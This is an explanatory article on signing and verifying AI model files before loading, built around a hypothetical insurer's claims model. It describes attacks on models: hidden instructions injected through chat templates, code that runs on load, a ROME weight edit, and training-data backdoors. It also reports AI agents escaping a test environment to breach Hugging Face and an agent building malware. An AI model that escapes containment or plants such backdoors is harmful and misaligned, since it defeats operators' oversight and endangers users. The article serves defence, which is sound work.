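# Verifying Model Attestations Before Loading: Keeping Unchecked AI Models Out of Production

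## Signatures, attestations and certificates for AI models

A model attestation is a signed statement by a named party about the files that make up an AI model. In a load-time check, an organisation that runs the model verifies this statement before a server loads the files. It can refuse them if the statement is missing, does not match the files, or comes from a signer it does not accept. Software publishers have signed programs and updates for decades, but the practice is less established for models. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) traces how models reach servers under Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. It describes the usual download as "verified against nothing".

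### An insurer's model and its route to memory

A hypothetical insurer uses a language model to summarise claims. The model has 70 billion parameters, or weights, which are the learned numbers that determine its output. Each weight takes two bytes (16 bits), so the weights total 140 GB.

The model artefact, meaning the full set of files needed to run the model, also includes some much smaller files. A configuration file describes the model's structure. A tokenizer cuts text into the units the model processes, and a chat template arranges a conversation into the single text the model reads. Some models also come with program code. For example, Hugging Face, the main hub for downloadable models, lists a small model called Apertus-v1.1-4B with two weight files of 4.98 GB and 2.67 GB, a tokenizer file of 17.1 MB and a configuration file of 834 bytes.

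A producer trained the insurer's model and uploaded the files to a hub. An engineer at the insurer downloaded them and copied them into a bucket, a storage area rented from a cloud provider. Whenever a server starts, a small program downloads the whole artefact from the bucket to the server's disk and exits. The model server then reads the files into memory and begins to answer requests. In KServe, a serving platform to which Kliukovkin contributes, the program that downloads the artefact is called the storage initializer.

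The server doesn't keep a copy of the files, so it downloads them again at every start. When Kliukovkin timed restarts with an artefact of this size, using random data in place of real weights, the median wait for a first answer was 40.7 minutes, nearly all of it download. For security, the repetition matters more than the delay. The files pass through the producer's machines, the hub, the insurer's own staff and the bucket before they reach the server's disk, and every restart repeats the last step. Even if the engineer checked the files carefully in March, that check doesn't cover the copy a server downloads when it restarts in June.

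### Digests and manifests

A digest, the fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function, is the basic tool for detecting changes to a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one bit of a 140 GB file produces a completely different digest, and no known method can find a second file with the same digest in a feasible amount of computation. Two people can therefore check whether they have the same file by comparing digests.

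A model consists of many files, so the producer makes a manifest that lists each file with its digest. The manifest for the insurer's model might look like this, cut down to three files and with invented, shortened digests.

| File | Size | SHA-256 digest |
|---|---|---|
| weights.safetensors | 140 GB | 9c41…e07b |
| config.json | 1 kB | 27fa…113d |
| chat_template.jinja | 4 kB | b80e…5a92 |

Hashing the manifest gives a single digest for the whole model, such as 4be1…c6d8. Changing any listed file changes that file's digest, which changes the manifest and therefore this root digest.

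The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project under the standards body OASIS. Its paper *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends a separate digest for each file in moderate and large models, rather than one hash of all the files as a single stream, because the digests can be calculated in parallel and a user who needs only some of the files can check only those. For extremely large models, the paper suggests digests for portions of files. It also advises against signing each file separately. Separate signatures take more work, and a configuration file from one release could be combined with weights from another while every signature remained valid.

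A manifest protects only the files it lists. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and other auxiliary files that producers often leave unsigned, or that somebody modifies after signing. The attack cannot succeed if the producer signs the entire release and the operator verifies all of it when the model runs. The paper says such complete signing is rare on open model hubs, where people treat templates and configuration as interface code that they may edit freely. Complete signing is also inconvenient, because the producer has to sign again after every edit. In the Apertus listing, for example, someone revised the README about two months after the weights were uploaded.

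Suppose the producer publishes the root digest in a text file next to the model, and the insurer's engineer copies both into the bucket. An attacker who can write to the bucket replaces the weights, computes the new digest and overwrites the text file. When the server next starts, it checks the weights against the text file and finds a match. A digest stored this way will catch a truncated download, but it gives no protection against anyone who can replace both files.

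The digest does help if the insurer keeps it somewhere the attacker cannot write, such as the server's own deployment settings, a practice called digest pinning. According to Kliukovkin's analysis, pinning guards against corruption, a compromised bucket, and a reference that someone has quietly pointed at other files. However, the insurer still has to obtain the right digest for every version, and the digest doesn't identify who made the files.

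### Signatures and certificates

A digital signature supplies the missing origin. The producer creates a pair of mathematically linked keys, keeps the private key secret and gives out the public one. Among the definitions in NIST's *digital signature* entry, from the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a description of the signature as two functions applied in turn, first a hash and then a signing function. With M for the manifest and H for the hash function:

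- The producer computes *s* = Sign(private key, H(M)) and publishes *s* with the model.
- The insurer computes Verify(public key, H(M), *s*), which returns valid or invalid.

If the result is valid, the insurer's server reads the expected digests from M, recomputes the digest of each file on its disk and accepts the model only if they all match. All 140 GB are hashed, but only the manifest, a few kilobytes of text, is signed.

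With signing in place, an attacker who can write to the bucket can still swap the weights and rewrite the manifest, but without the private key he cannot make a signature that verifies with the producer's public key. He can also delete the signature, so a server has to treat a missing signature as a failure. According to NIST, a signature provides origin authentication, data integrity and non-repudiation (the signer cannot credibly deny having signed), but not confidentiality. Anyone who can read the bucket can still copy the weights.

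All this assumes that the insurer has the right public key. If the server fetches the key from the bucket along with everything else, the attacker can create his own key pair, sign his own manifest and replace the public key, just as he could replace the digest.

Certificates address this problem. IEEE's *Digital signatures* explains that a certificate is itself a signed document, in which a certificate authority binds a public key to an identity. The insurer checks the producer's signature with the key in the certificate, then checks the certificate with the authority's key, and continues up the chain to a root certificate it already trusts. The chain can end there only because the insurer obtained the root certificate some other way. One root, installed once, can cover many producers and all their future releases. But the insurer then depends on other people being careful, because signatures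 made with a stolen key or under a certificate issued to an impostor still pass verification.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a signature file format that accepts bare keys, self-signed certificates and short-lived credentials tied to a login, as well as certificates issued by a certificate authority.

### Attestations and provenance

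Even a valid signature from a known producer doesn't show what the producer meant by it. It might mean "we made this", "we approve this for release" or "we scanned this for malware". *Software attestations*, a page from SLSA, a framework for securing software supply chains, describes a raw signature as carrying a single bit of information, whose meaning the signer and verifier have to agree on beforehand. Each additional meaning requires another set of keys.

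An attestation is signed text that states a claim by a named identity about an artefact, which it identifies by digest. In SLSA's terms, the subject identifies the artefact, the predicate contains the claim, and an envelope holds both with the signature. An attestation for the insurer's model could contain the following.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | claims-model, SHA-256 4be1…c6d8 |
| Predicate type | provenance |
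| Predicate | fine-tuned from base model B on dataset D, with version 12 of the training script |
| Signature | made with the producer's release key, over everything above |

In-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a widely used format for such statements, has software match subjects purely by digest and makes the name, here "claims-model", optional. An attestation therefore still applies to files that have been renamed, but not to different files given the same name. The specification also lets a subject carry digests from several hash functions and counts a match on any one of them as a match, so producer and consumer have to agree on which functions they accept. A verifier that still accepted MD5, an old function for which researchers can construct two different files with the same digest, would lose the protection that SHA-256 offers.

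The predicate in the table is a provenance record, which describes how the artefact was made and from which inputs. For ordinary software, such a record can sometimes be checked by rebuilding the program from its source and comparing digests. This is rarely possible for a trained model. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that nobody can reproduce a trained model bit for bit, so a matching hash doesn't show whether the model came from the procedure its attestation describes. The insurer knows who issued the record and that nobody has altered it since, but has to trust that the producer is honest and controls its own training systems well.

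### Three kinds of claim, and whose to believe

CoSAI sorts the claims a signer can make about a model into three categories:

- An integrity claim: the model has this digest.
- A provenance claim: the model came out of process P with inputs I.
- A generic property claim: the model has property P, for instance a certain score on a benchmark.

Software supply chains already use integrity and provenance claims. CoSAI argues that models need property claims too, because their behaviour is so hard to infer from anything else. All three kinds of claim end with "as attested by identity A", so the paper's main rule is that the consumer first decides whether to trust identity A, and only then validates the signature and considers the claim.

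The order matters because valid signatures are easy to obtain. An attacker can register a plausible company, get a genuine certificate in its name and correctly sign a malicious model. Software that checks only for a valid signature will accept that model. The insurer therefore needs a verification policy, its own written rules on which signers it accepts for which models and claims. It might accept digests and provenance from the producer, but test results only from its own validation team. CoSAI allows this, since parties other than the producer can issue separate attestations about the same model.

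If a signer is found to have made a false claim about a model, CoSAI's remedy is for the consumer to trust that signer less in future. This does little to help an insurer that has already settled a few thousand insurance claims using the model's summaries, although the signed statement at least establishes who made the false claim.

The paper overstates its case when it describes the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model as "completely eliminated". The claim holds for changes to the bytes if the consumer verifies them. But Kliukovkin notes that whoever controls the storage can still supply an older version, or a different model, that the same producer once signed. His design therefore has the policy specify the model's name and, where available, its version, as well as the signer.

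### What "attestation certificate" refers to

Vendors and engineers sometimes speak of an "attestation certificate" for a model. The phrase has no single standard meaning, and where it is formally defined, it refers to something other than a model. In a draft on logging in with hardware devices, the web standards consortium W3C (2017) defines it as the certificate for the key a device uses to attest to its own manufacture and capabilities. FIDO Alliance's *The Truth About Attestation* gives the example of the YubiKey 4, a security key whose units would all share one such certificate.

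"Attestation" on its own is no clearer. NIST lists two definitions side by side: a digital signature over measurements stored in hardware, and the issue of a statement that something fulfils specified requirements. In talk about AI models, the longer phrase usually refers to one of these:

| What people mean | What it concerns | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| A signed statement about a model | The model artefact, identified by digest | The producer, a tester or another named party |
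| The certificate behind the signature | A public key and its owner's identity | A certificate authority |
| A hardware report about a machine | The software the machine has started | A key protected by the machine's hardware |

The hardware report is a form of remote attestation, for which IETF's *RFC 9334* defines the roles. One machine produces evidence about itself, and another party relies on an appraisal of that evidence. Unless someone has arranged for the report to cover the model files, it can be accurate and still not show that the server has loaded the wrong model.

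Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes joining these pieces in one framework that runs from training data through weight signing and deployment to a signature on each output. The proposal is a single-author Internet-Draft that expires on 2 October 2026, not an adopted standard. An insurer whose supplier offers an "attestation certificate" should ask which digest it covers, who signed it and what the signer claims.

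### Integrity and safety

Digests, signatures and certificates help verify a model's integrity, meaning that the bytes on the insurer's disk are the ones the signer meant to release. Safety here means that the model behaves well when it runs, and a model can have either property without the other.

Suppose someone slipped doctored examples into the producer's training data, and the model now recommends payment for any claim that contains a certain phrase. The producer, unaware of this, hashes the files and signs the manifest as usual, and every check at the insurer succeeds. Conversely, a stray blank line in config.json changes the digest and makes the check fail, though the model would behave exactly as before. The server should still refuse the model, because it has no easy way to tell a harmless change from a harmful one. An engineer could read the difference in ordinary source code, but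 Cesarano and Monperrus observe that inspection alone cannot reveal the behaviour that trained weights encode.

CoSAI concedes that signing alone does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, and asks producers to test their models as well. Property claims can deliver the results of these tests to the server. For example, the insurer's validation team might run 2,000 old insurance claims through the model and sign the score together with the digest 4be1…c6d8. The server could then refuse any model that lacks this attestation, and the insurer would know that its own team had tested exactly these bytes. But if none of the 2,000 claims contained the phrase, the doctored model would pass the test and receive the attestation.

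## What can happen when a model is loaded unchecked

The insurer's server reads whatever files it finds in the bucket. Unchecked files can contain malicious code that runs on the server while the model loads and can steal passwords within seconds. An attacker can also alter the producer's weights so that the model gives wrong answers on chosen subjects. Even without an attacker, the server can load a damaged file or an outdated version. Altered weights or an old version may feed wrong summaries into claims decisions for months before anyone notices.

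### Code that runs during loading

On 24 November 2026 a new account on Hugging Face published a model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned, a name that suggests a tuned copy of one of Meta's small Llama models. It contained a program for stealing credentials. JFrog, a software supply-chain security company, reported the case that day in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, which ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises. The attacker had given the program three ways to start: pickle files, Python code in the repository and the chat template.

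Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects to disk. A pickle file consists of instructions that a program carries out in order when it loads the file. One instruction imports a function by name, and another calls that function with arguments from the file. PyTorch, the library most developers use to train language models, has long saved models this way, with the file naming the PyTorch function that rebuilds an array of weights and supplying its arguments. But the format doesn't restrict which function a file may name, so a file can also call one that passes a command to the operating system. The model may then load normally, and the engineer sees nothing unusual.

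Loading a model file can run malicious code even if the file is broken. ReversingLabs, another security company, found malicious Python code in broken pickle files in PyTorch models from Hugging Face, whose scanning tool could not examine the files properly. A program that loads a broken file carries out every instruction before the damaged point, then stops with an error.

PyTorch's maintainers reduced this risk in version 2.6, released in January 2025. By default, PyTorch now accepts only a list of functions it needs to rebuild weights. ThreatRoundup says this default blocks the pickle files in the November model. Earlier versions offered the same restriction as an option, but in April 2025 the maintainers disclosed that attackers could get around it in versions up to 2.5.1. An insurer is still exposed if it runs an old version or turned the restriction off to load an older model.

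### What the safetensors format removes

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to keep code out of weight files. A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header, followed by the header itself and then only numbers. The header lists each tensor (an array of weights) with its number type, its dimensions and the positions where its bytes begin and end.

A header entry might describe 8,192 rows by 8,192 columns of two-byte values, stored from position 0 to 134,217,728. The loader can multiply 8,192 × 8,192 × 2 to check the length. The format has no way to name a function for the loader to call. Trail of Bits, a security firm that reviewed the format in 2023 for Hugging Face and two other organisations, found no critical flaw that would let a file run code.

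The insurer's weights are in a safetensors file, which prevents attacks through pickle files as long as the server accepts only safetensors. Some loading software looks for a safetensors file first and loads a pickle file if there is none. An attacker who can write to the bucket could then delete the safetensors file and upload a malicious pickle file.

Safetensors also covers only the weights. The configuration, tokenizer, chat template and any Python code are separate files. The format does not prevent an attacker from changing the weight values.

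### Code in the repository and in the template

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, has built-in code for the common model designs. A producer with a new design can put Python files next to the weights and add an `auto_map` entry to config.json so the library can find them. The library runs these files only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. Engineers set it because some legitimate models will not load otherwise.

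The November model used this mechanism. Its configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python files, and anyone who loaded it with the setting on ran the credential stealer before the library had read any weights. A configuration file of perhaps a kilobyte can therefore determine which program a server runs. Five hours after the first upload, the same account published mistral-7b-utterance, which had no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to find. Hugging Face showed no warning on it.

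The remaining route was the chat template. Chat templates are small programs written in Jinja, a language with conditions and loops, and the server runs the template on every conversation. In its ordinary mode, Jinja lets a template access the Python objects around it, and through them an attacker can reach functions that execute commands. Transformers uses a restricted mode, called a sandbox, which blocked the November template's attempt. A server that renders templates with ordinary Jinja lacks this protection.

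Once started, the program read its own settings and those of the container's first process, where operators often keep passwords and keys. It also took the Kubernetes service-account token, which a workload uses to identify itself to the cluster. It then uploaded everything to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A firewall that lets a model server download from Hugging Face may well allow uploads too. ThreatRoundup advises operators to block uploads from such servers.

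On the insurer's server, those settings could include the credential for the bucket. If that credential allowed writing as well as reading, the attacker could replace the files that every other server downloads at its next start, and one unchecked load would compromise the whole service.

But the attacker was careless, and fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had built it and published that machine's secrets. From these, JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, made for offensive security work and running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the model. Nobody has identified the person who directed the agent. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

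The second model searched for storage paths and database settings that appear to belong to one particular model-serving platform, so whoever directed the agent was apparently targeting production servers.

### Templates that change the model's answers

A template can do harm just by adding text to the conversation, without running any code outside its sandbox. For example, the insurer's template could contain an extra condition that, if a claim mentions a certain garage, adds an instruction to describe the damage as consistent with the accident. The model would follow this instruction because nothing in its input distinguishes it from the insurer's own. The claims handler would see the claim and the summary but not the added instruction, and the weights would be exactly what the producer released.

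Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, found two attackers doing this on the hub. Their models were in GGUF, a format popular for running models on one's own computer. A GGUF file contains the model's weights, settings and template.

One attacker, timdedid, targeted AI agents that can run commands. When the user's message contains a trigger phrase, the template inserts a fake system directive to download and run a script. Otherwise, the model behaves normally.

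In the other campaign, which Düzgün calls Mir2k, the attacker uploaded two models with a Windows remote access program appended after the last tensor. GGUF loaders read only the parts of the file that the header points to, so the models loaded without errors and worked. On 26 November 2026 the attacker rewrote both models' templates to make them begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. A user who copied and ran that line would extract the hidden program from the model file and start it.

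In one of the two files, the attacker put about half a megabyte of filler after the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, he compressed the program, which removed the byte patterns that virus scanners recognise. The trick doesn't work with safetensors, because its loader rejects a file unless the listed tensors fill it exactly.

An engineer who had read the templates before 26 November would not have found the instruction. A service that downloads its model from the hub at every start could then have picked up the new template at its next restart, even if no one at the company had changed anything. The insurer's copy in the bucket would not have changed. A digest of the whole file catches the edit in either case. It also covers the bytes after the last tensor, which the loader never reads.

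Researchers had described these techniques earlier. Düzgün credits Pillar Security, which demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, and Fogel and colleagues (2026), who measured the attack on 18 models and four inference engines (the programs that run a model). Hiding malware in a model file goes back at least to EvilModel in 2021, which put it in the low bits of the weights. Using one bit per weight, a model the size of the insurer's could hide 8.75 GB. Such a payload does nothing until another program extracts it, and the Mir2k campaign relied on the user for that step.

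### A fake release from OpenAI

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer discovered a malicious imitation, which it describes in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The attackers had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. Their only real change was to add an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

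The script printed fake training output while it called a function named `_verify_checksum_integrity()`. Despite its name, the function switched off the check on the remote server's certificate, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. Several steps later, a program on the victim's Windows computer was collecting browser passwords, session cookies, Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. On Linux and macOS, the script failed silently.

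The attackers kept the command on the text-sharing site, so they could replace the malware without changing the repository or its digest. This limits any check of a model's files, because a digest doesn't determine what will run if one of those files is allowed to fetch and run something else.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The number of real victims is unknown but was probably far smaller than the download count. HiddenLayer also found six earlier repositories with a nearly identical script, uploaded under another account on 24 April.

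A model server would not have run this script, since it reads only the files its loader needs. An engineer trying out a new model on a Windows laptop is a more likely victim. That laptop may hold the password for the bucket, which is why HiddenLayer tells anyone who ran the script to wipe the machine and replace every credential stored on it. A check that runs only on production servers would come too late to protect the engineer.

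### How rare malicious models are

Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious models, about one repository in 655,000. All five were the work of the two attackers described above. The models had 2,428 downloads in total. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so the number of "victims" in his title is at best an upper limit.

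This rate is low, but it probably understates the problem. The scan counted only models still online on one day, so it left out the fake Privacy Filter and the 13 repositories that Hugging Face had disabled two days earlier. All five finds were GGUF files, and the tool Düzgün published checks for poisoned templates and hidden bytes, not malicious pickle files or Python code.

The Next Web (2026) reports a much larger number from Protect AI, a security company that scans the hub in partnership with Hugging Face. Protect AI examined more than four million models and identified about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them. That is about 1.3 per cent of the models, and some 10,000 times as many as Düzgün found. Düzgün counted models that carried an actual attack, whereas a scanner can reasonably flag a pickle file because it calls an unusual function, whatever the function is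 for. The larger number is therefore better read as a count of files worth checking than as a count of attacks.

Neither rate measures the insurer's own risk, because nobody picks a model at random. The risk from this sort of attack is much lower than one in 655,000 for an engineer who takes a well-known model from its producer's real page, but on 7 May it was much higher for an engineer who picked the top model on the trending list.

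### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

Downloading a model from the producer's real page is safe only if nobody has changed the files. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and gained access to Hugging Face's production systems.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the break-in began with a dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data processing: a loader that ran code supplied with the dataset, and a template injection in a dataset's configuration. From there the agents collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. The two weaknesses closely resemble the repository code and the chat template in the November model.

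Hugging Face wrote that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (the applications it hosts), and that it had verified its container images and published packages as clean. Eleven days later it published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post that compares the public accounts, reports that the agents obtained write permissions and reached a small number of source-control repositories and a secret object containing 136 keys. Hugging Face found no unauthorised commit, container image or package that had shipped.

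The blog post warns that the absence of an unauthorised release does not mean that nobody had the access to make one. There is no particular reason to doubt Hugging Face's conclusion. But an operator who downloaded a model between 11 July, when the agents entered the production systems, and 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off their access, had only the company's word for it, and not until 16 July. If the producer had signed the model with a key kept outside the hub, the operator could have settled the question for that model himself by hashing the files.

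### Altered weights

Changing a model's behaviour by editing its weights takes more skill than adding a line to a template, but the change is harder to find. In July 2023 the French startup Mithril Security demonstrated this attack in *PoisonGPT*. It altered GPT-J-6B, a model from the research group EleutherAI, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. The model answered much as before on other subjects. The company uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, which leaves out the "h" in the group's real name.

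They used rank-one model editing (ROME), a technique Meng, Bau and colleagues had published in 2022 in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME treats certain matrices in a language model as a kind of lookup table. When the model processes a subject such as "the first man on the Moon", one of its layers represents the subject as a list of numbers *k*. Multiplying *k* by the layer's weight matrix *W* gives another list, *v* = *Wk*, which encodes what the model associates with that subject.

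An attacker who wants the subject *k*\* to lead to a new association *v*\* replaces *W* with

*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) *u*ᵀ / (*u*ᵀ*k*\*), where *u* = *C*⁻¹*k*\*

The matrix *C* summarises the subjects the layer normally handles, and the editor estimates it from ordinary text. When the new matrix *W*′ is multiplied by *k*\*, the fraction *u*ᵀ*k*\* / *u*ᵀ*k*\* equals one and the result is exactly *v*\*. For an unrelated subject *k*, the product *u*ᵀ*k* is close to zero, so *W*′*k* stays close to *Wk* and the model keeps its other knowledge. In GPT-J, such an edit changes a single matrix with about 67 million weights, roughly one per cent of the model, and requires no new training run.

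The same technique might alter the insurer's model so that it wrongly describes flood damage as covered by the basic home policy. Its summaries of theft and fire claims would remain correct. An engineer would need the original weights for comparison. With them, he would see at once that one matrix had changed, but he could not tell from the numbers what the false information was.

Mithril tested the edited model on ToxiGen, a benchmark for recognising toxic language, and its accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. This is unsurprising, because a test of toxic language isn't designed to detect a false statement about the Moon, but it shows that a buyer can't rely on general benchmark scores to reveal a narrow edit. Mithril had a commercial interest in the demonstration because it was developing a product for certifying where models come from, but the method was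 public and anyone could repeat it.

### Poisoning the training data

An attacker who can't tamper with a model's finished weights may still be able to tamper with the text it learns from. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) examines how much text this would take. The research was done at Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

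The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, from about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a short trigger string and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and otherwise work normally. The researchers trained three copies of every configuration to test whether chance affected the results. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, for a total of 72 models.

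To measure the attack's success, the researchers gave each model 300 clean passages with and without the trigger and calculated the perplexity of its continuations, which rises as the text becomes more random. The attack didn't work reliably with 100 poisoned documents, but it worked at every model size with 250. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of its training text.

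Surprisingly, the number of poisoned documents needed stayed the same as models grew. Researchers had usually expressed poisoning as a share of the training data, which implies that larger models are harder to poison because an attacker has to supply more text. If poisoning required a fixed share of 0.1 per cent, an attacker would have to place 260 million tokens in the largest model's training data, over 600 times as many as the 250 documents contained. With a language model, an attacker can write 250 web pages in an afternoon. Getting them into a particular producer's training data is harder because producers filter what they collect, and the study doesn't measure how hard it is.

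It is uncertain how far the result applies to the insurer, whose model has more than five times as many parameters as the largest one in the study. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that anyone would notice, and the study leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models and subtler behaviour. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the researchers fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present. That experiment is closer to the insurer's situation, because the model's producer fine-tuned it on a comparatively small dataset that fewer people had examined.

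*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), an earlier study by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, suggests that a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) can survive the further training a model usually goes through before release, so operators shouldn't count on that training to remove it. When 0.1 per cent of the original data was poisoned, the effects of three of the four attacks were still measurable after later training. The attack that makes a model produce gibberish survived when only 0.001 per cent was poisoned.

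Later work has focused on finding backdoors in finished models. In February 2026 Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which describes a method for recovering an unknown trigger from a model whose weights are available. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, and the method uses prompts that can make them repeat parts of those examples. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A backdoor that only biases the insurer's summaries towards payment would be harder to find.

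Mithril made PoisonGPT by changing a model that EleutherAI had already released, so the files no longer matched the original. Poisoned data introduces the backdoor during training, so no clean original exists and the producer unknowingly signs a backdoored model.

### Damaged files and wrong versions

The most ordinary failures involve no attacker. A download may stop partway, a disk may return a wrong byte, or an engineer may copy the wrong folder into the storage bucket.

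Some of these failures cause an error when the model is loaded. A safetensors file that breaks off halfway will not load, because the tensors listed in its header no longer fit the file. A wrong bit in the weights causes no such error, since any pattern of bits decodes to some value. The effect depends on which bit is wrong. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing the lowest bit alters a weight by less than one per cent, which nobody would notice in a model with 70 billion weights. Changing the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.01 into about 3.4 × 10³⁶, which would probably ruin every answer. Changing a bit in between might make one weight 16 times too large, with an effect that is hard to predict or even detect. The file's digest changes in all these cases.

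A wrong version is more troublesome, because every file in it is intact. Suppose the insurer changed its policy terms in January and the producer supplied a model tuned to the new ones. If a server still loads the December version, the summaries will be fluent and well organised but will apply the old terms. The mistake can also affect only part of an artefact. If the new model is loaded with an old configuration file that lacks the setting for long documents, it may summarise a two-page claim correctly but produce an incoherent summary of an eighty-page one.

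Such mixtures are more likely when the same model reference can point to different versions over time. On Hugging Face, a download that doesn't specify a revision fetches whatever the main branch contains at that moment, so two servers that start an hour apart can run different models. ThreatRoundup recommends naming a specific commit, which identifies a fixed state of the repository. This also protects against a malicious edit like the one to the Mir2k templates, though it doesn't help an operator who chose a malicious repository in the first place.

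An attacker can also exploit an old version. If the December model has a known weakness, he can put its files back in the bucket. Their signatures are still valid, so only a policy that states the expected version will stop the rollback.

### What a load-time check would have stopped

The table applies the same test to each case, on the assumption that the operator verifies the complete artefact before anything reads it and rejects the model if the check fails.

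| Case | Would a load-time check have stopped it? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights replaced in the insurer's bucket | Yes | The digests no longer match the signed manifest |
| Damaged download or wrong bit | Yes | The digest changes |
| Hosted model altered in a breach of the hub (Hugging Face found no sign of this in July 2026) | Yes | The producer must have signed with a key that the intruder could not reach |
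| Older version with a valid signature | Only with a suitable policy | The policy must state the version |
| Fake Privacy Filter, May 2026 | Only with a suitable policy | The policy must accept only OpenAI's signature for this model, and the engineer must check before running the script |
| JFrog's credential-stealing models, November 2026 | Only with a suitable policy | The attacker could have signed his own files |
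| timdedid's GGUF models, November 2026 | Only with a suitable policy | The attacker wrote the template himself |
| Mir2k templates rewritten after upload, November 2026 | Partly | A pinned digest catches the edit, but the first upload already contained the malware |
| PoisonGPT, 2023 | Only with a suitable policy | The policy must name EleutherAI, and "EleuterAI" must not match |
| Backdoor from about 250 poisoned documents | No | The producer signs the model with the backdoor already in it |

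A sceptic could conclude from this table that signing adds little and that the money would be better spent on testing models. The plain "yes" answers are for a hypothetical attack, an accident and a breach in which nobody found any altered models. In all the 2026 attacks, the attackers published their own files and waited for someone to load them, rather than changing a reputable producer's files on their way to an operator. An engineer who went to the producer's real page would have avoided every one of these attacks without any cryptography. Signatures are useless against poisoned training data, the one attack in the table that a careful engineer can't avoid this way.

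The sceptic is right about poisoned data, and that a signature check without a list of accepted signers would have let all the impostors through. But going to the real page is also a check on the signer, done once and by eye. That check failed for everyone who mistook Open-OSS for OpenAI. A program that compares names exactly would catch a one-letter difference, like the one in "EleuterAI", that a person could easily miss. The insurer's servers also start at three in the morning, when no engineer is checking a web page.

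Signing also reduces the number of people and systems the insurer has to trust. Without it, the model is only as safe as the producer's account on the hub, the hub's own systems, the laptop of the engineer who copied the files and every credential that can write to the bucket. With a signature and a policy, the insurer can largely stop worrying about changes to the files at any of these points. It still has to trust the producer, the custody of the producer's signing key, its own policy and the program that enforces it. But guarding one key is much easier than guarding everything that touches 140 GB of files on their way to a server.

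Recording the results of these checks also helps after something has gone wrong. Suppose the producer announces that somebody poisoned the dataset behind one of its releases. If the insurer's servers recorded the model's digest and signer at every start, its staff can look up which servers loaded that release and when, and review the claims it summarised. Without that record, they know only that a folder called claims-model was in the bucket, and they would have to review every claim since the model went into service.

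## Signing a model with tools built for software

A model's producer has to sign it before a server can check the signature. Most signing tools come from ordinary software, whose publishers have long had to deal with altered downloads, compromised build servers and stolen keys. The tools needed few changes to work for models, mainly a better way to sign many large files together.

### Code signing and the SolarWinds attack

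Code signing guards against an attacker who alters a program on its way from the publisher to the user. The publisher signs the finished program, and the user's operating system checks the signature before installing it. This protects the program after it is signed, but doesn't help if someone tampered with it earlier.

In early 2020 intruders used this gap at SolarWinds, a US company whose Orion product monitors corporate networks. They planted a program on the server that built Orion. Whenever the server began to compile Orion, the program replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, then put the original back, so developers who read the source code saw nothing unusual. SolarWinds signed the result with its own certificate, as it did with every release, and published it as a normal update. Up to 18,000 customers installed it. The security company FireEye discovered the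 backdoor only in December, when it traced a break-in on its own network to an Orion update.

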